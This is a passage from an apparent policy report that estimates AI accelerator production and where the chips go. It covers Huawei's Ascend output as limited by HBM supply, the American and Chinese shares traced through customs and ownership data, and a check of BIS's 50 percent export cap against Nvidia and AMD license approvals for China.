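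The memory supply allowed for the higher numbers. Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million after packaging losses. Each 910C needs two computing dies, and Huawei had enough of those too, having obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of export controls. Kessler's figure might have covered only chips with dies made in China, which would explain some of the difference. A teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

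About 800,000 is the better estimate for 2025. However, the two analyses that support it, by Epoch AI and by Patel and colleagues, rely on the same stockpile estimate, so an error in that estimate could affect both.

### Chinese output in 2026

Estimates for 2026 differ more, largely because they are based on different assumptions about where Huawei gets its memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM dies, enough for 600,000 accelerators. The 600,000 figure works only if "dies" means finished stacks. If it means single layers, stacked eight high, 7 million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators.

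Feith (2026), in Senate testimony, cited an estimate from IFP that Huawei would produce computing power equal to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. At 2.53 H100e per B300, that is about 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It divides them by memory source:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
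| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The rows that include smuggled memory are the least reliable. To estimate the amount smuggled, Epoch AI took the revenue of two Samsung distributors above their normal level, assumed that this excess came from smuggling, and divided it by $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

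The estimate for Chinese HBM also depends on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut the estimated number of Huawei chips using Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Even the lower number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the source. If none of Huawei's HBM is Chinese, the 240,000 950DTs in the table either used foreign memory or were not made.

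The memory limit rules out the highest estimate, that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. US officials had considered such estimates when deciding to allow H200 sales, according to a news report cited by the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the chip at scale without foreign parts. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the foreign stockpile at its largest. Even if Chinese HBM supplied four times as many chips as in the table, Huawei could make only about 1.5 million accelerators with HBM.

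### Adding Chinese chips to the world total

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. If so, Chinese output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100e, a little under 4 percent of the roughly 30 million H100e that designers worldwide are likely to sell. This amount has to be added to a world total based on TSMC's packaging, but not to one based on Epoch AI's sales database, which already includes Huawei and Cambricon.

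Chinese-made HBM requires a separate adjustment. CXMT's output adds to the supply from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so as it grows, a limit based only on those three companies will miss more Chinese accelerators. The chips Huawei made with stacks that Samsung sold to China don't need this adjustment, because analysts had already counted that memory in the 2024 world supply.

### Accelerators without HBM

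An HBM count leaves out about half of Huawei's estimated chips for 2026. The Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the computing dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, so a shortage of HBM doesn't limit production of the 950PR.

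The 950PR has the same computing die as the 950DT, and therefore the same H100e rating, but its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Huawei designed it for processing users' prompts, a part of running a model that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning and for running them at large scale. The 950PRs' total of 380,000 H100e therefore probably overstates how much they could add to a frontier training run. Leaving them out of an inventory for a halt would still be risky, since software can sometimes reduce the need for bandwidth.

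Other companies sell accelerators without HBM too. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory. Nvidia's L40 and its gaming cards also use graphics memory, while Groq and Cerebras have built chips that keep their working data in memory on the processor. Sales figures or logic wafers can be used to count these chips, but neither HBM nor CoWoS supply limits how many exist.

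## Customs and ownership data on where the chips went

Most AI chips go to data centers in the United States and never need an export license. Anyone comparing licenses with total world chip production has to subtract this American share, then divide the rest by country, because the license rules for China, Malaysia and Japan differ.

Customs records make this possible, since most leading AI chips cross at least one border before reaching a data center. Epoch AI used such records to build AI Chip Imports, a database it released on October 27, 2026 and updated on November 12. It estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. By the end of June 2026, designers had sold roughly 31 million H100e, which these shares would divide as follows:

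| Location | Share of computing power | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 22 million |
| China | 10% | 3 million |
| All other countries | 18% | 6 million |

The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database, gives it as 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. If about 11 million H100e were sold in those six months, the share up to the end of 2025 must have been about 69 percent, but Epoch AI had earlier put it at about 75 percent. On a stock of 20 million H100e, that six-point difference is 1.2 million H100e, more than the computing power of all the chips BIS had approved for China by May.

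### Finding AI chips in customs records

Epoch AI's tracing starts with Taiwan's exports, which contain most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips because companies package nearly all of them there. Other countries' records can show where the chips went next. Chinese firms package Huawei's chips in China, so Epoch AI also uses data on Chinese production.

Taiwan's export data are becoming a less complete starting point for tracking chips. Intel now packages some of Google's and Amazon's chips at plants outside Taiwan. If Intel packages a TPU in the United States and Google installs it there, the finished chip never crosses a border. Only its computing die does, as a bare piece of silicon.

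Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. It has no code for AI chips, which can appear under several headings:

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | Nvidia's complete systems |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia's accelerators and graphics cards |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator boards |
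| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Chips not yet mounted on a board |

Nvidia's own classifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which cautions that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. The US government faces the same problem with its 25 percent tariff on advanced chips. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the tariff applies to goods under the first three codes in the table, which also cover ordinary computer equipment.

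A poor choice of customs codes can reverse the ranking of countries. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, an analysis from a trade-data site, adds up 2023 imports under codes 8542.31 and 8471.80. Hong Kong ranks first with $66.9 billion, China second with $53.4 billion, and the United States fifth with $20.2 billion, less than 8 percent of the top ten's total. Nvidia uses neither code for its accelerators or servers, and Hong Kong re-exports much of what it imports.

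Adding more import codes doesn't solve the problem. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* describes a study in which the economist Waugh had a language model sort US import codes by their relevance to AI. The model rated 645 codes highly relevant, including one for refined copper. That list is useful for studying how AI affects the trade deficit, but it is far too broad for counting chips.

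Price and growth can help separate AI servers from other goods. Eight Nvidia B300s cost about $344,000 before the rest of the server, so AI servers stand out wherever customs services record quantities as well as values. Growth helps on the busiest routes. Taiwan's exports of servers to the United States rose from $2.8 billion in 2017 to $72.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Even if trade in ordinary servers had tripled since 2017, half a year of it would be only about 6 percent of the latest figure. On a smaller route, a few hundred million dollars of ordinary computers could easily be mistaken for AI servers.

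An analyst must then convert dollars into computing power, and the rate varies widely between chips. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for 2025, Nvidia's H20 cost about $80,000 per H100e and its B300 about $17,000. A billion dollars of H20s therefore has about a fifth of the computing power of a billion dollars of B300s, so a country's share of spending can differ greatly from its share of computing power.

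何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, partly because export controls keep it from buying faster models. The average chip in China is thus about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

### Chips that arrive inside servers

Trade statistics count a chip as a chip only if it crosses the border by itself, not inside another product. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, covers chips of all kinds, including those in phones and dishwashers. It puts reported US chip imports in 2024 at only $40 billion, or 3 percent of the world's. The United States produces roughly 10 percent of the world's chips but consumes about a quarter of them, so reported imports and domestic production together cover only about half of its consumption. AEI concludes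 that most of the rest arrives inside finished products.

The same statistics exaggerate the importance of countries that assemble electronics. Vietnam imports $48 billion of chips, more than the United States, but most of them leave again as packaged chips or inside phones and other devices. Over half of Taiwan's chips go to China, where some are put into iPhones sold around the world.

An analyst who searched customs data only for semiconductors would miss most AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan exports leapfrog China* reports that Taiwan sent the United States $145.8 billion of goods in 2025 under chapter 84 of the customs list, which includes servers, and only $28.8 billion under chapter 85, which includes semiconductors.

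Taiwan's chapter 84 exports also provide a rough check on Epoch AI's result. They totaled $238.6 billion in 2025, and 61 percent went directly to the United States. Mexico imported another $15.1 billion of servers from Taiwan that year. If nearly all of those went on to the United States, the American share was about 67 percent. That is close to Epoch AI's 72 percent, although chapter 84 includes many kinds of machinery and the periods differ.

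### Assembly in third countries

A server may pass through several countries before it is used. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025. In the same six months, Mexico exported more than $60.4 billion of servers to the United States. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble many of these servers in Mexico, so adding the two flows would count some chips twice. Using only Taiwan's export records would count those chips as being in Mexico.

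The solution is to calculate what stays in each country:

chips added = imports + domestic production − exports

Suppose Taiwan ships 100 chips to the United States and 40 to Mexico, and Mexico sends 38 of those 40 on to the United States inside servers. Adding up both countries' imports counts those 38 chips twice and gives 178 instead of 140. Subtracting Mexico's exports leaves 138 chips in the United States and 2 in Mexico. The calculation works only if each country records its exports as carefully as its imports, and if analysts can tell how many chips are in each server.

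The H200s licensed for China must enter the United States before Nvidia can export them, so the United States is a transit country for these chips. A database that counted American imports without subtracting exports would place chips already sold to China in the United States. That would be the worst location error for a comparison with license records, because the licenses cover those same chips.

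Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz says the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. An estimate of where the chips went would count those servers in China rather than Malaysia if it used China's import figure instead of Malaysia's export figure.

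Customs records avoid one serious problem with company accounts, which may list sales by the customer's billing address. In fiscal 2025, Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent by shipments, because many customers handle their invoices there and have the hardware delivered elsewhere. An estimate based on billing addresses would have wrongly ranked Singapore among the world's largest AI computing centers.

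### Who owns the chips

A second way to divide the total is by owner. In its AI Chip Owners database, Epoch AI assigns the chips in its sales estimates to companies, using financial reports, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

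Epoch AI's database counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, so it lists very few chips for OpenAI and Anthropic, although they use a great deal of computing power. The database also doesn't give the chips' locations. It counts Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates, which needed export licenses, together with its chips in Virginia.

Some chips have no clear owner. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority to an "Other" category and leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China.

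The concentration of ownership would be very useful for a halt, because a government could ask five companies for inventories and learn where most of the world's AI computing power is, including the part abroad. But the 29 percent owned by others was about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than three times what OpenAI was using.

### Registers of AI supercomputers

A third approach is to list individual installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiles a dataset of known AI supercomputers from public sources. By early 2025, about 75 percent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies owned 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019.

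Unlike customs and ownership data, a register lists sites that inspectors can visit, but this one covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. If it covers 15 percent, the American systems in it make up about 11 percent of the world total, and the true American share could in theory be anywhere from 11 to 96 percent, depending on where the unlisted systems are. The 75 percent figure is a good estimate of the American share only if the listed systems are typical of the rest.

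The AI clusters in Epoch AI's data may not be typical, because some countries and companies disclose more than others. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used this data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

Coverage has since improved, at least for the largest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 list has more than 60 data centers, three of them in China. Liang puts their combined capacity at about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the computing power deployed worldwide. That would make the world total about 44 million H100e, well above the 31 million sold by the end of June. The 12 million probably includes some data centers still under construction, so it is uncertain what share of the chips already running the list covers.

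### Where the three agree

| Data | Basis | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Imports, 2022 to 2026 | Location | 72% | About 10% |
| AI Chip Owners, end of 2025 | Owner | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Pilz and colleagues, early 2025 | Location of known systems | About 75% | 15% |

All three put the share held by the United States or its companies at between 70 and 75 percent. IFP also gave roughly 75 percent for the computing power deployed in the United States in March 2026. The first two agree partly by coincidence, because they measure different things. The five companies have many chips abroad, while other owners, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, have large data centers in the United States. If the five kept 85 percent of their computing power in the United States, they would account for about 60 percent of the world total there, and other owners would have to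 supply the remaining 12 percentage points of the US share.

The estimates aren't fully independent either, since Epoch AI contributed to all three. But border records and company accounts are different kinds of evidence, so an error in one would not necessarily affect the other. The American share is probably within several points of 72 percent. A share as low as 50 percent would be hard to explain without large errors in both the customs and the ownership data.

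The estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, and smuggling could explain much of the difference between the two lower ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate to the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned openly gives about 8 percent of the world total, and the range gives 6 to 13 percent. Customs data could include some of these chips, because smugglers may hide a chip's destination when exporting it but still declare a server when it enters China. The 15 percent figure is older, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has been falling.

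For most licenses, it is better to compare the world total by where chips are than by who owns them, because whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on where it is going. Ownership data also matter for Malaysia and the four other countries where the November 2026 rule treats American-owned recipients differently. Identical shipments to the same city in these countries can leave different records if only one recipient is American-owned.

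## Checking the 50 percent export cap against outside estimates

BIS's January 2026 rule caps exports of H200s and similar chips to China at half the amount shipped to users in the United States. Exporters report the US figure to BIS, which keeps it confidential, but outsiders can estimate it from sales and location data and roughly check whether the licenses fit under the cap. Nvidia's approvals probably fit, but AMD's are about ten times the estimated cap for its chip.

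### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must meet the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth described earlier and have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for re-exports from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. These limits are hard to reconcile with the August report that most of each Chinese buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

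To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must also provide data or certifications on four points about US supply:

- The number of units of the chip shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.
- Evidence that exports to China and Macau will have no more than half the total TPP of the same chips shipped for US use, counted from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application.
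- A certification that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including models it is not exporting.
- A certification that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.

An applicant can promise to submit the certification before export instead of attaching it to the application. BIS could therefore approve a license before seeing evidence that the exports fit under the cap. An applicant that neither certifies nor promises to do so faces a presumption of denial, though BIS could still approve the license.

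### Whether the cap applies to each product

The rule's introduction limits exports of a product to half of US shipments "of that product". The regulation itself refers to the "same advanced computing commodities" and identifies them by TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption. The H200 and MI325X differ by about 30 percent in TPP alone, so the natural reading is that each has its own cap.

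The cap appears to apply to all applicants combined. The regulation counts total exports to China, not just the applicant's, so two distributors selling H200s would have to share one cap. For a single model, a cap on TPP is the same as a cap on units. It is less clear how the cap applies when one application covers several models, because the exporter might add their TPP together.

Officials also discussed two limits that are not in the rule. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that AMD's chips would count toward each buyer's 75,000-chip limit. A longer version of the story in The Edge Singapore added that the administration had earlier set a limit of one million chips for China as a whole.

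### Nvidia's approvals

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated both caps in March from Epoch AI's sales figures. It assumed that about half of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 were H200s, because Nvidia didn't ship the H200 in large numbers until about the third quarter of 2024. It also assumed that 75 percent of each chip's sales went to the United States.

| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
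|---|---|---|
| Estimated world sales by late 2025 | 2.1 million | 79,200 |
| Estimated US share (75%) | 1.58 million | 59,000 |
| Estimated cap (half the US share) | 787,500 | 29,600 |
| Approved for China by May 2026 | 272,000 to 580,000 | 300,000 to 608,000 |
| US shipments needed to support the approvals | 544,000 to 1.16 million | 600,000 to 1.2 million |

Even if all 307,868 chips not assigned to either supplier were Nvidia's, its approvals would come to only 74 percent of the estimated H200 cap.

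The result depends mostly on what share of Hoppers were H200s, which Nvidia has never published. Exports of 580,000 chips would fit under the cap only if H200s made up at least 36 percent of the Hoppers sold. If their share was between 40 and 60 percent, and the US share of sales was between 65 and 85 percent, the cap was between about 560,000 and 1.1 million. Nvidia's approvals could exceed the cap only if nearly all the unassigned chips were Nvidia's and both shares were near the low ends of those ranges.

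IFP allowed for such uncertainty by giving a ceiling of about one million chips for the two models together. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* also cites the think tank CNAS's estimate of 900,000 H200-equivalents, which includes AMD's chips. The cap can rise as US sales continue, but probably not by much. Nvidia sold only about 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all were H200s, they would have raised Nvidia's cap by fewer than 9,000 chips.

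Actual exports are further below the cap. IFP reports that Chinese buyers were offered H200s at about $27,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October would be about 89,000 chips. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts those sales at 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, up from 1 percent in the previous quarter. Unless data center revenue fell, the previous quarter's licensed sales were at most about $1.1 billion. The total for both quarters would then be at most about 130,000 H200s, or a sixth of the estimated cap.

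The requests could not have fit under the cap. ServerNews reports that applications for Alibaba alone covered 950,000 chips, more than IFP's estimate for all H200 exports.

### Whether exports displace chips for US buyers

Exporters must stay under the cap and also certify that their exports will not disadvantage US buyers. IFP considered existing stock and new production separately.

IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive US customers of chips. Nvidia already had enough unsold H200s to cover all of its approvals, and US buyers had largely moved on to Blackwell chips. But some of them might buy H200s at a lower price, and under IFP's test, exports displace US supply if even one US customer would have bought the chips at the price offered to China. IFP found H200s listed online in the United States for about $30,000 to $34,000, above the reported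 Chinese price, although some large customers could buy them for $17,000 to $19,000. BIS would need Nvidia's confidential orders and prices to determine whether any US customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price.

IFP thought new production would almost certainly displace chips for US buyers in 2026, because memory, packaging and advanced wafers were all scarce. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same memory. If the supply of that memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s means giving up about 75,000 B200s (100,000 × 6/8). By IFP's figures, those B200s would have about 1.7 times the total computing power of the H200s.

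IFP presents this as the maximum trade-off. Fewer B200s would be lost if something other than memory limited production. By the wafer figures given earlier, the packaging capacity for 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 56,000 B200s, and the wafer capacity for their computing dies would be enough for 50,000. Some of the lost B200s would also have gone to buyers outside the United States.

Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, which could have displaced up to about 190,000 B200s. In early March it paused H200 production while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and reportedly gave the capacity to its newer Rubin chips. IFP considers this direct evidence of the trade-off between making H200s and making newer chips. Later in March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said H200 production was restarting.

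IFP and the rule both use "divert" to mean this loss of supply, not smuggling. A lawful H200 export can displace a B200, which is then never made or reaches its buyer later. A smuggler who buys a chip from existing stock may displace nothing. In a halt, smuggling would add to the chips that inspectors have to find, whereas displacement reduces the computing power produced. A certification that exports will not divert US supply is therefore not evidence of where the exported chips will end up.

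### AMD's approvals

If the 50 percent cap applies to each product separately, approvals for at least 300,000 MI325Xs mean that AMD must have shipped at least 600,000 in the United States. If 75 percent of its MI325X sales were in the United States, AMD must have sold at least 800,000 worldwide, about ten times the estimate of 79,200. One of its four known approvals, for 75,000 chips, would alone require US shipments of 150,000, nearly twice the estimated world total.

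AMD's revenue makes sales on that scale very unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that the company earned between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion from all its AI chips in the first nine months of 2025. Even at the lowest price Epoch AI assumes, 800,000 MI325Xs would have brought in $8 billion. A late surge in MI325X sales is unlikely too, because AMD's newer MI350 series accounted for most of its AI chip revenue in the third quarter.

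A packaging count is a weaker test. If an MI325X needs about as much packaging as a Blackwell, 600,000 of them would have used nearly 40,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 wafers in 2025, so packaging alone can't rule out 600,000 chips.

More generous assumptions raise AMD's estimated cap but do not bring it up to 300,000:

| Assumption | Estimated AMD cap |
|---|---|
| IFP's central estimate | 29,600 |
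| World sales of 122,000, the most IFP thought likely in 2025, with 75% in the US | 46,000 |
| The same sales, all in the US | 61,000 |
| Highest plausible MI325X revenue, lowest price, 75% in the US | 77,000 |
| Older MI300 chips counted as the same product | 190,000 to 280,000 |

The fourth row uses the top of Epoch AI's range for AMD's AI chip revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2025. It assumes the MI325X accounted for 20 percent of that revenue in the first quarter, 40 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. At $10,000 per chip, that comes to about 206,000 MI325X chips worldwide.

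### Possible explanations

AMD is unlikely to have sold ten times as many MI325Xs as outsiders estimate. An error that large would be exceptional, since even Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was only 1.8 times too high. IFP also reports that Microsoft tested the MI325X but did not order it.

**AMD counted other chips.** The MI325X is an updated MI300X with more memory. AMD earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, mostly from the MI300 series. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, that is 500,000 to 750,000 chips, which gives the last row of the table. Counting these chips comes close to explaining the approvals, but it conflicts with the regulation, which distinguishes products partly by memory.

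**BIS may have applied one cap to both companies.** IFP's two estimates add up to about 830,000 H100e, while the approved chips amount to 980,000 to 1.08 million H100e. The approvals would then exceed the cap by 18 to 30 percent, which the uncertainty in H200 sales could explain. But AMD would have needed Nvidia's US sales figures to show that it was under such a cap, and the regulation has no provision for AMD to get them.

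**BIS made an exception.** It can approve an application despite a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department told reporters that it based its approach to H200 licensing on the January rule, according to J News Network, but the quoted statement does not mention AMD's chip.

The cap will apply when the chips ship, because the regulation limits exports rather than approvals. BIS can issue a license on a promise to certify later, so AMD could hold licenses for 300,000 chips but lawfully export only about 30,000. Nobody has published how many chips AMD has delivered.

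The last explanation seems the most likely. AMD's four known approvals are all for exactly 75,000 chips, the limit per buyer that Bloomberg reported, and the total for both companies is below the administration's upper bound of one million. Officials probably set the quantities by buyer rather than by calculating half of AMD's US sales.

If AMD and Nvidia chips also count toward the same limit for each buyer, as Bloomberg reported, then ByteDance and Tencent could each receive 75,000 chips in total, not the 150,000 each that their approvals add up to. AMD could then lawfully deliver fewer than 300,000 chips. But its approvals for DiDi and Kuaishou alone would still cover 150,000, about five times its estimated cap.

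AMD could also have more trouble than Nvidia with the certification on foundry capacity. IFP thinks AMD probably doesn't have many MI325Xs in stock, so AMD would have to make most of the approved chips. These chips would use the same kind of memory as the B200, and TSMC would have to make their computing dies on production lines it could otherwise use for newer chips.

### How large a discrepancy the test can find

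Outside estimates were accurate enough to flag AMD's approvals because the mismatch was about tenfold, but they could not reliably detect a breach of 20 or 30 percent. If Nvidia's true cap were 560,000, the low end of the range above, it could export 800,000 H200s and still appear close to IFP's central estimate. The extra 240,000 chips would be more than enough for a frontier training run.

The test also cannot show why a mismatch exists. The most useful missing number is AMD's count of MI325Xs shipped for use in the United States, which the rule requires it to give BIS when it applies. A count near 60,000 would support the outside estimate and mean BIS had approved far more chips than AMD could export under the cap. A count of 600,000 would mean the outside estimate was badly wrong. If those 600,000 chips were 75 percent of AMD's MI325X sales, the estimated world total would be missing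 about 720,000 MI325Xs, or 950,000 H100e, which is nearly 5 percent of the estimated world stock at the end of 2025.

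## What fraction of the world's AI chips the licenses account for

The chips that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026 have about 3.5 percent of the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that period. Nvidia has sold only a small part of what it had permission to sell, so the chips actually sold under these licenses account for a few tenths of a percent. Announced licenses for the Gulf states would add 1 or 2 percentage points. Even if every foreign shipment needed a license, the license records could cover only about a quarter of the world's chips, because the rest are in the United States or come from Chinese designers.

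### Three coverage shares

Three totals are useful for calculating coverage shares:

- **World share:** licensed chips ÷ all AI chips in the world
- **Foreign share:** licensed chips ÷ all AI chips outside the United States
- **Compliance share:** licensed chips delivered ÷ all delivered chips that needed a license

Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, 70 in the United States and 30 abroad. Five of the 30 abroad needed an export license, and exporters got one for four of them. Licenses then cover 4 percent of all chips (the world share), about 13 percent of chips abroad (the foreign share) and 80 percent of chips that needed a license (the compliance share).

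The world share shows what fraction of the world's AI chips the license files could help locate in a halt. The foreign share leaves out the chips that American inspectors could find in the United States. The compliance share measures whether exporters obey the rules. It would be 100 percent if nobody broke them, even if the licenses covered only a few chips.

Public data are good enough to estimate the world share and the foreign share for approved exports to China and, less precisely, to the Gulf. They aren't enough to estimate the compliance share, because nobody outside the government knows how many chips needed a license.

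### Approved chips as a share of the world stock

The first step is to convert the approved chips to H100e. The released tables cover 879,868 chips, but the supplier of 307,868 of them was unclear from published lists of the main buyers. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that counted almost 580,000 Nvidia chips. This matches the total if all the unclear ones were Nvidia's (272,000 + 307,868 = 579,868), which leaves 300,000 for AMD.

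An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.32, so the approvals come to:

580,000 × 1 + 300,000 × 1.32 ≈ 980,000 H100e

The licenses account for 4.9 percent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, which was about 20 million H100e. The stock could have been anywhere from 16 to 24 million, so the share could be from 4.1 to 6.1 percent.

But BIS kept approving licenses until May, while the world stock was growing quickly. Designers sold about 5 million H100e in the first quarter of 2026 and about 6 million in the second. By May 11, the date of the BIS summary, the stock had reached about 28 million H100e, and the licenses accounted for 3.5 percent of it, with a range of 2.9 to 4.3 percent. This figure is better for the approvals as a whole because it compares both counts on the same day.

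An out-of-date world total can make the licenses' share too high. Dividing the approvals by the January total in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives 6.5 percent, nearly twice the share for May.

The approved chips were not yet part of the total on May 11, because Nvidia and AMD had not sold them. Adding their 980,000 H100e to the 28 million lowers the share only from 3.5 to 3.4 percent.

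The licenses look more important when compared with recent sales. Designers sold about 9 million H100e worldwide between the start of December and May 11, and the approvals from those months were equal to about 11 percent of that. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100e made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. The approved chips would have increased that total by about half.

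### How many licensed chips have shipped

All of these shares are calculated as if every approved chip ships. Most had not shipped by late 2026, although the evidence conflicts on how many had left the United States.

Deliveries of H200s to China started late. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement. Only small shipments had followed by mid-August.

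Nvidia's revenue gives the best estimate of sales since then. The figures for the two quarters up to October 25 imply that Nvidia sold between 60,000 and 146,000 licensed H200s, depending on the price and on how much it sold in the first of those quarters. The world stock was about 40 million H100e at the end of September, so the licensed chips actually sold made up between 0.1 and 0.4 percent of it.

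That range leaves out AMD, which has not said how many MI325Xs it delivered. If AMD had shipped the 30,000 or so that the 50 percent export cap probably allows, the share would be about 0.1 percentage points higher.

A Reuters story from early November, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), suggests a much larger number. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports to the mainland, although Chinese technology companies wanted the chips.

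This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion, several times what Nvidia says it sold. Nvidia may have sent unsold chips to Hong Kong to wait for import approvals, in which case they would not appear in its revenue. It reportedly held 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which would have been enough. The 600,000 is also slightly more than the 580,000 that BIS had approved by May, so either BIS has approved more since then or the sources' figure is a little too high.

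If the report is right, "shipped" can mean at least three things for these licenses: a chip has left the United States, a Chinese company has bought it, or it has reached a data center on the mainland. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a chip needs a license even to reach a warehouse there. For a halt, leaving the United States matters most, because American inspectors would have no authority over 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, whether or not anyone had paid for them. Those chips would be about 1.5 percent of the world stock at the end of September.

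The evidence for sales is stronger than for the stockpile, because Nvidia reports revenue to its investors, while the stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources. But both figures could be correct, in which case sales would understate the chips that have left American control by about 80 percent or more.

### Licenses for the Gulf states

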